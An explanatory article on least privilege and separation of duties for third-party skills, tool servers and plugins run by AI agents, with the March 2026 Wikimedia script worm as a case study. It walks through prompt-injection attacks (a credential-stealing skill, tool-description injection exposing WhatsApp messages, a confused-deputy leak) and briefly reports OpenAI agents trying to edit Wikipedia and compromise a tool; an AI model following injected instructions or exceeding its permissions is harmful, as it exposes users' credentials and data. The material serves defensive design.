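# Least privilege and separation of duties for third-party code run by AI agents

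## Outside code in AI agents and whose rights it uses

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code and reading the results. People extend agents, like browsers and code editors, by installing software that strangers wrote. An addition is a third-party component if its author neither made the agent nor owns the account the agent works under. It usually runs with the agent's own privileges. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, these include access to a developer's files, credentials, terminals and outside services.

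Two rules from general computer security limit the damage. Least privilege means that each user and program holds only the rights its current task needs. Separation of duties means that no single person or account can complete every step of a sensitive action, so more than one party must agree before the action takes effect.

### The kinds of component

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the common format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also include scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. The agent starts with only the name and description, reads the instructions when a task calls for the skill, and opens the other files when the instructions point to them.

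*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) defines a skill as S = (M, W, P, T, V), where M is the metadata describing the capability, W the workflow the agent executes, P the permissions the workflow needs, T the tools or services it calls, and V the record of version and origin. The file format requires a name and a description but not a list of permissions, so a user may have to work out P by reading the scripts and instructions.

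A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic popularised from November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) illustrates the traffic with a travel assistant. The language model turns the traveller's wish into a structured request, and a client library translates that into a protocol message. The server matches the message to one of its tools, which looks up flights or visa rules and returns the result. Some tool servers run on the user's own machine, where most people start them under their own user account, according to the developer blog den.dev. Others run on a remote machine and may request the user's authorization before acting on the user's data.

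A hook is an action that the agent's software performs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session (a startup hook) or just before the agent uses a tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a hook is often a shell command, and the model does not decide whether that command runs. Anthropic warns that these commands run with the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file the user can. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files until the user accepts a dialog about trusting the folder. In a non-interactive session, such as one started by another program, no dialog appears and Claude Code treats the folder as trusted, so it runs hooks that a stranger committed to the repository even though the user never approved the folder.

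A Claude Code plugin can bundle skills, hooks, tool servers and further agents, and installing it also installs any other plugins it depends on. Anthropic advises users to read the list of parts before they install, but for a plugin from a local or custom catalogue, the screen may show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. A plugin's tool servers start automatically once the user enables it. Kapner (2026) writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, an article on Red Hat's developer site, that the plugin gets full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables (settings, often including passwords and keys, that programs inherit when they start). Kapner adds that the ecosystem has no central vetting, code signing or sandbox (an environment that limits the files, network addresses and programs that code can reach).

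Editor extensions, which add functions to a code editor, are older than agents and follow the same pattern. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code runs them in a process called the extension host. Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* states that this process has the same permissions as the editor, so an extension can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. Microsoft's marketplace scans extensions for malware before publishing them, which blocks some malicious ones but doesn't limit the permissions of those it publishes.

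A user script is JavaScript that a wiki user writes and that runs in the browser of whoever loads it, with that person's rights on the wiki. The same script can therefore do more when an administrator loads it than when an ordinary reader does. The Wikimedia script incident of March 2026 centered on a user script and involved no AI agent.

### One installation, step by step

Suppose a developer using Claude Code finds a community skill for filling in PDF forms. The loading order described below follows Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, but the theft is invented.

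1. The developer copies the skill's folder into the skills directory of her home folder. She uses her own rights to do so, and none of the stranger's code runs yet.
2. When Claude Code starts, it puts the skill's name and description into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any request. Claude Code runs under her account and reads the file with her rights. A stranger's words now sit beside the instructions of the agent's maker.
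3. She asks the agent to fill in a tax form. The request matches the description, so the agent issues a shell command that reads SKILL.md into its context, the text from which the model works. The command runs with her rights.
4. The instructions call for a script, fill_form.py. The agent starts it through the shell, and the new process also belongs to her account. The script's code never enters the model's context; the agent receives only what the script prints, for instance a line reporting success.
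5. The script opens the PDF, as its description promised. It also opens the folder with her private keys and reads the environment variables in which her other programs keep their access tokens. The operating system checks whether her account may read them, and it may.
6. The script sends what it found to a server that its author controls. In Claude Code a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer, so the connection succeeds. The author can now present her tokens from another machine, and the services that issued them will treat the requests as hers.

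The operating system never checked the stranger's rights, because the stranger has no account on her computer. It worked correctly, comparing her account with her own files and getting the right result each time. But it did not check whether a form-filling script needed private keys.

The agent was also an unreliable source on what the skill did. It chose the skill based on a description written by the skill's author. Badhe and Tiwari find this weakness in agent planning generally, because planners rely almost entirely on metadata rather than observed behaviour. The agent then ran the code without reading it. An agent can inspect a script before running it, but the normal loading sequence doesn't require it to.

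How much harm the same script can do depends as much on where it runs as on what its author wrote. When a developer uses a skill through Anthropic's programming interface, it runs in a container, a closed-off environment, with no network access and no way to install further packages. The script would have access to the container's files instead of her home folder, and it could not connect to its author's server. On claude.ai, the consumer website, network access depends on user and administrator settings.

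### Accounts, credentials, tokens and sessions

An account is a system's record of a user, to which the system attaches rights. A credential is whatever proves control of the account, such as a password or a private key. A token is a string that a service issues so that a program can act for the account without knowing the password. A session is a series of requests that the service treats as coming from one signed-in user, usually because each carries the same session identifier.

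The developer in the example might have an account at GitHub, a site that hosts code. Her password is a credential. When she approves a tool server's connection to GitHub, GitHub issues a token that the server presents with each request. When she signs in through her browser, she opens a session. While it lasts, both she and a script running on GitHub's pages in her browser can change her code without entering the password again.

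Tokens and session identifiers are attractive to steal because they work for whoever holds them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) relies on bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them, and the NSA notes that the core specification does not require them to expire or change. MCP's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar risk for sessions. If an attacker obtains a session identifier, a server that makes no further check treats the attacker as the legitimate user. The document therefore forbids servers from using sessions as proof of identity.

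A token can also give far more access than is needed for the task its owner approved. In the GitHub case that the NSA reports, users gave the tool server blanket permission to act for them, which let its tools read and write in both public and private repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private material into a public repository without the owner's knowledge.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

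Ambient authority means rights that any code running in a session can use without naming or requesting them. For example, an editor extension that only changes text colours doesn't need access to the user's documents, but it can open them because the editor can. The extension's author did not have to request this access, and the user did not decide to grant it. In a blog post on editors, Voss contrasts this with a design in which an extension can use only what the system has given it, such as one project folder, and cannot open new files or connections on its own. The FreeBSD operating system already has a mechanism for this, called Capsicum, but Voss finds no editor that uses it.

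A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate rights gets it to use them on their behalf. Suppose a company's agent can open the salary file because the head of personnel uses the agent to prepare reports. An employee who cannot open the file adds a line to a shared document, asking that any summary of the document include the salary table. When the agent summarises the document for all staff, it opens the file and pastes in the table. The file server allows this because it checks only the agent's rights. Under ambient authority, the agent can use those rights without naming the person it is acting for. If the agent had been required to give a name and had named the employee, the server would have refused.

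In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents that includes this pattern (CISA, 2026). *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a commentary on the guidance, explains that such cases are hard to detect because a trusted agent did something it was allowed to do, so the audit logs look entirely legitimate.

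The deputy can also be ordinary web software, as in an attack described in the Model Context Protocol documentation. A tool server acts as a go-between for another company's service and uses one fixed name there for all its clients. When a user first approves the connection, the service stores a cookie in her browser to remember the approval. An attacker then registers a client with the go-between, gives a return address that he controls, and sends the user a link. When she clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. An authorization code goes to the attacker's address, and he exchanges it for tokens that let him act as her. The protocol's remedy is for the go-between to ask for consent separately for each client before forwarding the user to the service.

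### Harm through code and harm through text

In the PDF example, a script stole the private keys. A component can also do harm through text that the agent follows. Prompt injection is text that someone places in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. It works because instructions and other material both reach the model as text in its context. Even without a script, SKILL.md could have contained an instruction to read the private keys and include them in a web request. The agent would then have stolen the keys with its own tools, under the same rights as before.

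The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers used text alone to make an agent expose WhatsApp messages. They connected the agent to a trusted tool server for WhatsApp and a malicious server that had no access to any messages. The malicious server injected instructions through its tool descriptions, which the agent reads to learn what each tool does. These instructions made the agent a confused deputy, steering it into fetching messages through the trusted server and exposing them without notifying the user.

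Attacks often combine text and code. Help Net Security reports that in a campaign named ClawHavoc, attackers wrote skills whose instructions had the agent download and run a password-stealing program, presented as a routine setup step. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk, found malicious code in every malicious skill they confirmed by hand, and prompt injection in 91 percent of them. They suggest that the text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would reject, while the code does what text cannot. They drew these cases from skills that their own scanner had flagged, so the figures leave out whatever the scanner missed, possibly including attacks that use only text, which are easier to produce because the attacker does not need to know how to program.

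An attacker can reach an agent through a skill that isn't malicious. If the skill fetches web pages, forum posts or other outside material, the attacker can plant instructions there for the agent to retrieve, without changing the skill itself. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7 percent of the skills on ClawHub, a large public registry from which users install components, handle such material. They count this as exposure rather than malice, and many of the skills are harmless by design.

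Least privilege has to cover the agent while it follows a stranger's instructions, as well as the stranger's script. A sandbox that gives fill_form.py access to one PDF and no network would stop the theft in steps five and six, but the instructions in SKILL.md could still lead to the same theft if the agent outside the sandbox can read the keys and reach the internet. Separation of duties helps where the agent needs a dangerous right to do its job, such as the right to publish code. If a second person must confirm the release, neither the script nor an agent following the instructions can complete it with the developer's rights alone.

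## The Wikimedia script incident of March 2026

On 5 March 2026 a malicious script vandalised Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers and staff coordinate Wikipedia and its sister projects. A stranger had saved the script on Russian Wikipedia in 2024, and staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs these sites, accidentally triggered it during a security review. No AI agent took part, but an agent that loads community skills under a developer's account creates the same situation, in which a privileged account loads code that strangers wrote. A privileged account is one whose rights extend to other people's data, code or settings. The wikis' public edit histories make this case unusually easy to follow. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports a separate series of incidents in which OpenAI agents tried to edit Wikipedia pages and to compromise a note-taking tool.

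### Personal scripts, the sitewide script and who may edit it

The Wikimedia sites run on software called MediaWiki. It gives each user a page named common.js, and any JavaScript on that page runs whenever the user opens a page of the wiki while logged in. The user can write the code on the page itself or name a script stored elsewhere, which the browser then fetches and runs. For example, a writer for the Signpost, a newspaper published by Wikipedia volunteers, loads a script that adds buttons for tidying up links (*Single-page Edition*, 2026). Code on another personal page, global.js on Meta-Wiki, runs on all Wikimedia wikis.

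Each wiki also has a sitewide script, a page called MediaWiki:Common.js whose code runs for everyone who visits the site. Ordinary administrators could edit it until 2018, when MediaWiki's developers moved that right to a new group, the interface administrators. According to NYKevin's *Interface administrators and trusting trust*, they did so because of the attacks that a hostile sitewide script makes possible. English Wikipedia has about a thousand administrators but only 15 interface administrators, who must use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

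The split applied least privilege to people, since an administrator who blocks vandals does not need to edit the site's code. It did not restrict the code that interface administrators load. A personal script in an interface administrator's browser runs with that person's permissions, which is called ambient authority, so it can edit the sitewide script too.

### The course of 5 March

Volunteers from Russian Wikipedia traced the script to attacks in 2023 on two Russian-language wikis outside Wikimedia. They posted their findings in *The wikis are currently read-only*, a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public bug tracker. In 2024 a Russian Wikipedia user saved a copy of the script on a page of their own, where it did nothing unless someone loaded it.

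The rest happened within a few hours:

1. A Foundation employee edited the global.js page of a staff account on Meta-Wiki so that it loaded other users' scripts in bulk. One volunteer counted about 30 edits with 200 scripts each, or some 6,000 scripts in all. According to a commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026), they included the personal scripts of many users of the Portuguese, Spanish and Japanese Wikipedias, and the account belonged to a staff group with extensive permissions on all wikis.
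2. One of the scripts was the malicious one. It ran in the employee's browser and used the account's rights to write a loader, a short piece of code that fetches the rest, into the account's personal script and into Meta-Wiki's sitewide script.
3. Visitors to Meta-Wiki now ran the sitewide script in their own browsers. It overwrote the personal scripts of logged-in users, so that the code would follow them even after somebody cleaned the sitewide page.
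4. Accounts with advanced rights began to post a Russian message, "Закрываем проект" ("closing the project"), on many pages, and the script deleted other pages.
5. Staff reverted the changes by hand while other compromised accounts kept posting. When someone removed the malicious code from the sitewide script, the accounts of other visitors put it back. The Foundation therefore blocked editing on all its wikis.

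BleepingComputer, a technology news site whose article ThreatCluster reposted, did not initially know whether the employee had run the script on purpose or by accident, or whether an attacker had taken over the account. The Foundation said the same day that staff had "inadvertently activated dormant code" while reviewing user-written scripts, according to a statement quoted in a forum thread titled *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026). Volunteers guessed that the specific purpose was to test limits on requests to the wikis' programming interface.

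In a comment on NYKevin's essay, Bawolff argued that the incident involved no real vulnerability, because the whole system worked as intended. The server checked only the account's rights, like the operating system in the PDF example, and could not distinguish an edit made by the employee from one made by a stranger's code.

### Where the numbers come from

According to the Foundation's statement, the code was active for 23 minutes. BleepingComputer estimated that it changed about 3,996 pages and overwrote the personal scripts of about 85 users, and most reports repeat these figures. VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki* distinguishes the estimates from the Foundation's figure. Rambler's *«Википедию» атаковал портящий страницы JavaScript-червь*, a Russian news report, does the same and adds that the estimates are not an official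 count. If all the page changes fell within the 23 minutes, the script and its copies altered about 174 pages a minute, far more than a few people could revert by hand.

Reports disagree about which sites the script damaged. SC Media's *Wikimedia Foundation hit by JavaScript worm; editing restricted* says it vandalised several wikis, including Wikipedia. CNews' *Самораспространяющийся JavaScript-червь изуродовал «Википедию»* (2026) reports that, according to the Foundation, the script affected only Meta-Wiki and left the language editions of Wikipedia unchanged. The Foundation's account is more credible because the Foundation has the server logs, and a volunteer who had read the code said that the script did not try to spread to every wiki.

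Estimates of how long editing was blocked range from one to two hours. The Signpost gives roughly 16:00 to 17:00 UTC, while the Foundation's technical newsletter, republished by Planet Wikimedia (2026), gives two hours. A volunteer reported on the read-only ticket that they could not edit from 15:32. Pingoru's *Wikimedia incident* (2026), a copy of Wikimedia's status page, shows that staff were investigating at 15:36 and that the wikis were open for editing again at 17:09. Staff posted the status entries as events unfolded, and together with the volunteer's report they suggest that the block lasted a little over an hour and a half.

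It is also uncertain how long the script lay dormant. AUSCERT (2026), an Australian security organisation, dates the upload to March 2024, two years before the incident, but the Russian Wikipedia volunteers wrote that the script was inactive for a year and a half. Both can be right only if someone was still using or editing the page until the autumn of 2024. The code is older than either date, since it was used in the 2023 attacks.

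### Five causes

The damage reached its full extent only because the script ran in the employee's browser, changed the sitewide script, and spread through visitors' accounts. Five conditions made this possible.

The employee ran the scripts on a live site. Most organisations that develop software keep a separate copy of their systems for tests, and The Signpost points out that Wikimedia has a test wiki, test.wikipedia.org, as well as the Foundation's other testing environments. Running this script on the test wiki would probably have damaged only that wiki. This would be a weaker defence against a script written to attack several wikis, because the staff account's rights applied on all of them. The Signpost suggests that the test was either a quick one-off or too laborious to set up elsewhere. Wiki pages depend on many other pages, and MediaWiki offers no way to copy a page with everything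 it depends on without copying the entire wiki.

The employee ran the test from a privileged account. With an ordinary account, the malicious script would still have run, overwritten that account's personal script and defaced any pages the account could edit. But the server would have refused the change to the sitewide script, so other people's browsers would not have loaded the code from there. An ordinary account would therefore have prevented almost all the harm without new software. It can load user scripts just as well, though whether it would have suited the test depends on what the employee wanted to find out. The Signpost could not establish why the test needed such high privileges.

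Nobody had read the scripts before they ran. A careful reader would probably have caught this one, which a volunteer on the read-only ticket called well known and easy to notice, and so prevented the incident. But reading 6,000 scripts at one minute each would take 100 hours, and it would not show what a script fetches from another site when it runs. It would have been more practical to search the text of the scripts for code that edits pages and read only the scripts that contained it, without running any of them.

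Volunteers argued over how much blame the employee deserved. One wrote that no competent interface administrator would load thousands of scripts by unknown users. Another replied that people make mistakes and that the system has to allow for them. The second view is more useful for prevention, because telling staff to be careful does not limit what a script can do once someone makes a mistake.

The account had standing rights to edit the sitewide script, so it could do so even while its owner was only working on a personal page. Re-authentication would have required proof of identity before a sensitive edit and then unlocked the right for a short time. In the discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Editing sitewide JS/CSS pages should require elevated security*, one participant judged that this would not have prevented the first compromise but would have greatly reduced the spread. The first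 person to notice could have removed the malicious code, and visitors' accounts could not have put it back. Re-authentication might not have stopped the first compromise because a hostile script can wait until its user unlocks the right. This old and simple script may not have waited, in which case re-authentication would have protected the sitewide script from the start. Editors still dispute whether the protection is worth the interruptions.

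MediaWiki put the new sitewide script into effect as soon as the staff account saved it, without a second person checking the change. If a second interface administrator had needed to approve the edit, the malicious code would have waited in a queue and reached no visitors. Two-person approval would not have prevented the first compromise, and the code could still have used the staff account for anything that needed no approval, such as deleting pages and posting messages. Volunteers also objected that even the largest wikis have too few technical administrators to check every edit.

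### What a hostile interface administrator could have done

NYKevin wrote the essay in 2024, and The Signpost published it after the incident. It describes a three-stage attack based on the fact that sitewide JavaScript can do anything on Wikipedia that the user can do.

In the first stage, impersonation, the attacker's code makes edits, blocks users or hides log entries through the account of whoever opens a page. The resulting records look the same as those of deliberate actions, so investigators cannot tell them apart without analysing the code.

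In the second stage, the attacker conceals the change. Whoever controls the sitewide script can make it show an innocent version of an altered page or remove the attacker's edits from the displayed history. Users would see the real page if they turned off JavaScript or used safe mode, in which MediaWiki loads no custom scripts. But they would have to suspect that the page was false or come across the difference by chance.

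The third stage is persistence. The code installs itself in victims' personal scripts, perhaps only those of a few powerful accounts, so that it survives when the sitewide script is cleaned. It might also collect passwords through a false login page. NYKevin considers this the hardest stage for the attacker, since people can talk to each other outside the wiki and will eventually compare what they have seen. As one remedy, the essay suggests an automated account that reverts every change made to personal scripts during the attack. Most such accounts do not run JavaScript, so the malicious code could not deceive them.

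The March 2026 script used impersonation and a crude form of persistence, by overwriting personal scripts. Its activity was visible on page after page, which helped people notice it within minutes. The Signpost reports that the script also tried to load code from an outside address that no longer existed. If someone had still controlled that address, they could have chosen what ran in Meta-Wiki visitors' browsers.

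Bawolff considered vandalism the lesser danger because volunteers can revert it. An attacker who uses the same access to identify an anonymous editor for a government or a harasser does harm that can't be reverted, and has a strong reason to avoid notice. A volunteer also asked the Foundation to examine all of the thousands of other scripts that the staff account had loaded, because the most noticeable script was not necessarily the most harmful. Another participant thought the method of hiding that the volunteer had in mind was extremely unlikely, but agreed that checking the logs might be prudent and said the matter was being handled in a private ticket. On the day of the incident, the head of the Foundation's Product Safety and Integrity team said there was no reason to believe that a third party was actively attacking or that anyone's personal information had leaked.

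### The emergency response

Blocking all edits stopped the script from spreading while staff worked out what it did. The Foundation also disabled sitewide and personal scripts on all wikis. Some volunteers thought this excessive, since only Meta-Wiki had been damaged and many editors rely on scripts for their daily work. Another volunteer pointed out that if the script had taken over the accounts of stewards, who hold rights on every Wikimedia wiki, it could have spread malicious code to all of them. The code turned out not to do this, but the broad measure was reasonable because staff did not yet know that.

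Sitewide scripts came back before personal scripts. The status page reported most of them working again at 00:05 UTC on 6 March, almost eight and a half hours after its first notice. Staff and volunteers repaired the damaged pages without rolling back the database, so editors lost no saved work.

The third measure, a content security policy, lasted longer. Such a policy is a list that a site sends to the browser of the addresses from which its pages may load code or data. The Foundation had already been preparing one and put it into force early, without the notices it had planned to publish with it. Staff apologised for this on Wikimedia Phabricator's *CSP adjustments related to the 2026 user javascript incident* and called the policy transitional.

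The policy broke legitimate scripts that used outside sites. Editors lost tools that used map services, a script that fetched high-resolution scans from the Internet Archive for Wikisource, and at least two popular scripts for articles on music. The Foundation had spent a couple of months measuring which outside addresses the wikis' scripts used most, and had allowed many of them from the start. It declined to search for every remaining broken script and asked users to report the ones they wanted back. The ticket links to 22 resolved requests and one that the Foundation declined.

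The policy would not have stopped the incident, because the malicious script was stored on Russian Wikipedia and the policy allows all Wikipedia addresses. The script also tried to load more code from an outside address, which a policy of this kind might have blocked, but that address was already dead. Critics also objected that the list allows public code-hosting services where anybody can publish. Staff conceded that this leaves a lot of risk and said they would eventually remove those services, but argued that the list still blocks sites that attackers own completely. The policy therefore makes some future attacks harder, but it also burdened editors whose scripts had nothing to do with the incident.

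### What the Foundation published and changed

The Foundation does not appear to have published a detailed post-incident report. Five days after the incident, The Signpost complained that the official statement gave few specifics. Much of the detailed account therefore comes from edit histories and what volunteers pieced together from them. The edit histories show which scripts the staff account loaded, but not why the employee chose that account and that site.

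After the incident, the Wikimedia Foundation introduced a temporary requirement to re-authenticate for edits to sitewide scripts, including edits that a script makes through the API from within a browser. In April, staff said a less disruptive version would probably follow in May as part of a plan to secure code that users manage.

The Wikimedia Foundation also now requires two-factor authentication for sensitive roles, according to its security team's description of a 2026 conference talk. This protects an account if someone steals its password, but it would not have helped on 5 March, because the employee had logged in legitimately and the script used the open session. The same description lists protecting accounts on a site where "even the code is customizable" as upcoming work.

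## Least privilege and how excess permission is measured

Least privilege rules out excess permissions, which are rights that an account or program holds but does not need for its current task. On 5 March, the Wikimedia employee's staff account had an excess permission because it could change Meta-Wiki's sitewide script, while the employee only needed to edit one personal page.

### The definition

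Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check because fewer programs held it. Least privilege is one of the paper's eight design principles, which they regarded as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review, which may show that the violation is harmless.

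*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes least privilege as control AC-6. The control allows users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. AI agents and the scripts they start are such processes.

Several numbered additions to AC-6 are relevant to third-party code. AC-6(2) requires people with security-related rights to use an ordinary account for everything else. At Wikimedia, this would have kept the script test out of the privileged account. AC-6(7) requires periodic review of whether users still need their rights. AC-6(8) prohibits software from running with more rights than the person using it, because that person would gain the extra rights indirectly. *Access Control*, from FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud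 services for government use, applies AC-6(8) to all software except documented exceptions.

AC-6(8) would have helped with the company agent that pasted the salary table into a summary, because the agent could open a file the employee could not. The control would not have protected the developer who installed the PDF skill, because the script ran with exactly her rights.

### Isolation, malware detection and authority

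Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a division into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. A calendar skill in such a compartment could not read the calendar. Least privilege would allow that access and no other. A compartment can also contain more than the skill needs. If a container holds the developer's private keys and has a network connection, a skill inside it can steal the keys without breaking out.

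Least privilege limits what a component can do regardless of who wrote it, whereas malware detection tries to establish whether the author meant harm. An honest author's skill may hold excess permissions that an attacker can exploit through indirect prompt injection. A malicious skill that can open only one PDF and has no network access can do little, even if every scanner has missed it.

Permission is different from authority. A permission is something the system lets a program do directly, such as read a file. Authority is everything the program can bring about, including what it can get other programs to do. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Checking whether he has permission to open the file isn't enough, because he might be able to change the list of people who can open it, or change who controls that list.

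With agents, third-party code often gains authority indirectly, through text. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious tool server had no permission to read messages, but it had authority over them through the agent. A skill that may write to only one file can also gain authority this way. If that file holds Claude Code's settings for a folder the user already trusts, the skill can add a hook that runs with the user's full permissions. An inventory of the skill's permissions would list only write access to one file, which looks harmless.

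### The formula and an example

Let G be the set of rights granted to a component, and let N(t) be the set that task t needs. The excess is

E(t) = G − N(t),

that is, every right in G that is not in N(t). The reverse difference, N(t) − G, contains the rights that the task needs and the component lacks. If it has any members, the task fails. Least privilege aims to make both differences empty.

Suppose an agent has 12 rights. It can read its owner's calendar, contacts, mail, chat messages, files, photos, browsing history, private code, bug tracker, team wiki and sales database, and it can publish code packages under her name. The owner installs a calendar skill, which runs with all 12 rights, and asks what she has on Thursday. N(t) contains only the right to read the calendar, so the excess is 11 rights, or 92 percent of the grant. If she then asks the agent to move an appointment, N(t) also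 includes the right to change the calendar. The agent lacks that right, so the task fails even though 11 of the rights it does have are still unnecessary.

How much permission is excess depends on the task as well as the skill. Rights set once, at installation, must cover everything that any of the skill's tasks may need, so some of them are excess during each task. Rights that expire when the task ends reduce this excess.

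### Why counting rights is not enough

The owner could cut the excess from 11 rights to one by removing the ten unneeded rights to read. But the skill could still publish a malicious package under her name, and the package would run on the computers of everyone who installed it. Removing only the right to publish would be safer, even though it would leave ten excess rights instead of one. A malicious skill could still read her mail and photos, but it couldn't send them to anyone.

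Giving each right a weight and adding up the weights would correct part of this, since publishing would weigh more than reading. But a sum misses combinations, and the danger of one right often depends on another. Reading private code does little harm if nothing can leave the machine, but much more if the skill can also publish a package containing that code. Some rights also give access to others. If the owner keeps her publishing token in a file, the right to read her files in effect includes the right to publish.

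The formula also assumes that each task has one smallest set of rights. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this using Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations each permission allows. Xu generated tasks from the tables and looked for grants that were sufficient and minimal, meaning that no other sufficient grant allowed only some of the same operations. About 30 to 33 percent of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had at least two such grants, neither of which contained the other. For Google, the share was about 3 percent. The tasks came from the structure of the tables, not from real agents' work, so these rates may differ in practice.

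One of Xu's examples is reading descriptive data about a project in BigQuery, Google's database service. A program can do this with a permission covering 286 operations in 10 services, including writing to BigQuery, or with a read-only permission covering 565 operations in 27 services. An owner who fears damaged data should choose the read-only permission. If she is more worried about leaks, the narrower one may be better, although it allows writing.

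Even the smallest available grant can allow far more than a task needs, because companies bundle permissions. Listing account summaries in Google Analytics takes one operation. The two minimal grants that cover it allow 73 and 148 operations, so either one includes at least 72 that the task doesn't need.

Official risk scales help little with such choices. Microsoft gives each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Xu found two minimal grants for the same task that both had level 4, though one reached 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other reached 11. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of over-privilege in agent skills, rates a set of rights by its most powerful member, so adding ten lesser rights to the right to publish would not change the rating. Xu also compared grants by their number of operations, number of write operations, number of services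 and extent of administrative powers. For 28.7 percent of the Google pairs in which neither grant contained the other, two of these measures ranked the pair in opposite orders. Xu therefore recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That seems right, because the choice depends on which harm the owner most wants to avoid.

### Excess in phone apps and cloud accounts

Researchers measured excess permission long before agent skills existed. In 2011, a tool named Stowaway checked whether Android apps requested permissions they didn't need. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Maliciousness* that similar studies of browser extensions and voice assistants followed, and that developers in all these ecosystems requested more permissions than they needed.

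Cloud services show the same pattern. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study that classed 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to code) as over-privileged.

Figures based on use need some care, because an unused right may still be needed later. An administrator may go a year without restoring a backup. The formula correctly counts the right to do so as excess during each ordinary task that year, but permanently deleting it would leave the administrator unable to restore data after a disk failure.

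### SkillScope: unneeded actions in 68,312 skills

For agent skills, the largest of these measurements comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*. They judge single actions against the user's request. An action a is over-privileged under a request p if

type(a) ∈ T and (not Auth(a, p) or Unnec(a, p)).

Here T is a list of sensitive action types, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. Auth(a, p) means the request covers the action, including its data and destination. Unnec(a, p) means the skill still completes the task when the researchers remove the action.

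One real skill, called deep-work, records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for a chart of the last seven days, the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram and to collect the computer's identifiers, network settings and command history for transmission. The chart requires none of this. With other skills, whether an action is excessive depends on the request. If a user asks a code-analysis skill to upload its report, the upload is legitimate, but it is over-privileged if the user wanted only a local summary.

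Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable ones. For each skill, their software mapped the actions in the instructions and the code. A language model then flagged 8,328 skills with actions that did not fit their stated purpose. For these, the software wrote user requests that would lead to the suspicious action and ran the skill twice in a closed environment, once with the action and once without it. A model compared the two runs and judged whether the request had authorised the action.

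This confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 skills, or 9.6 percent. The excess privilege came from the instructions in 5,541 of these skills and from the code in 1,498, with 449 counted in both groups. A reviewer who examined only the code would therefore have missed about three quarters of the cases.

In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 others. The researchers also checked 300 flagged skills from the marketplaces by hand and estimated that about 94 percent of the findings were correct. Harmless skills in the marketplaces must therefore trigger far fewer false alarms than those in the test, because the test's rate would have produced about 3,700 wrongly flagged skills, more than half of all those flagged. This makes the estimate of 9.6 percent plausible, although the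 same team built the tool and did the checking. The tool cannot detect behaviour that appears neither in the files nor in the test runs.

Wu and colleagues say that SkillScope is not a general malware detector, and they argue that malware scanners are insufficient for finding excess permissions. Their own comparison only partly supports this. The best of six existing scanners, MalSkills, found 86 of the 100 over-privileged skills, with 12 false alarms, while the worst found 14. A good malware scanner can therefore flag many over-privileged skills, but it classifies each skill as a whole and doesn't distinguish an action the user requested, such as an upload, from an unwanted one. SkillScope does, and it can also rewrite a skill so that the action runs only when the task calls for it.

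### Intent against exposure

Pandey and colleagues measured malicious intent separately from what a skill could do. They scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those hardly anyone uses, so their percentages describe the sample and not the marketplaces as a whole.

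A language model read every file of each skill and recorded its capabilities, such as running shell commands or reading credentials. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, and a model from another company assessed the records of most of these runs. Each skill received a threat score for signs of malicious intent and a separate exposure score, from 0 to 10, for how far its capabilities reached and how much features such as autonomy and memory amplified them.

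The scan classed 338 skills, or 5.4 percent, as suspicious or malicious, but 70 percent of all skills had at least one elevated capability and half could run shell commands. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 had a benign verdict, so a marketplace that removed every suspicious or malicious skill would still keep four fifths of the most exposed ones. To check for undetected malware, reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats.

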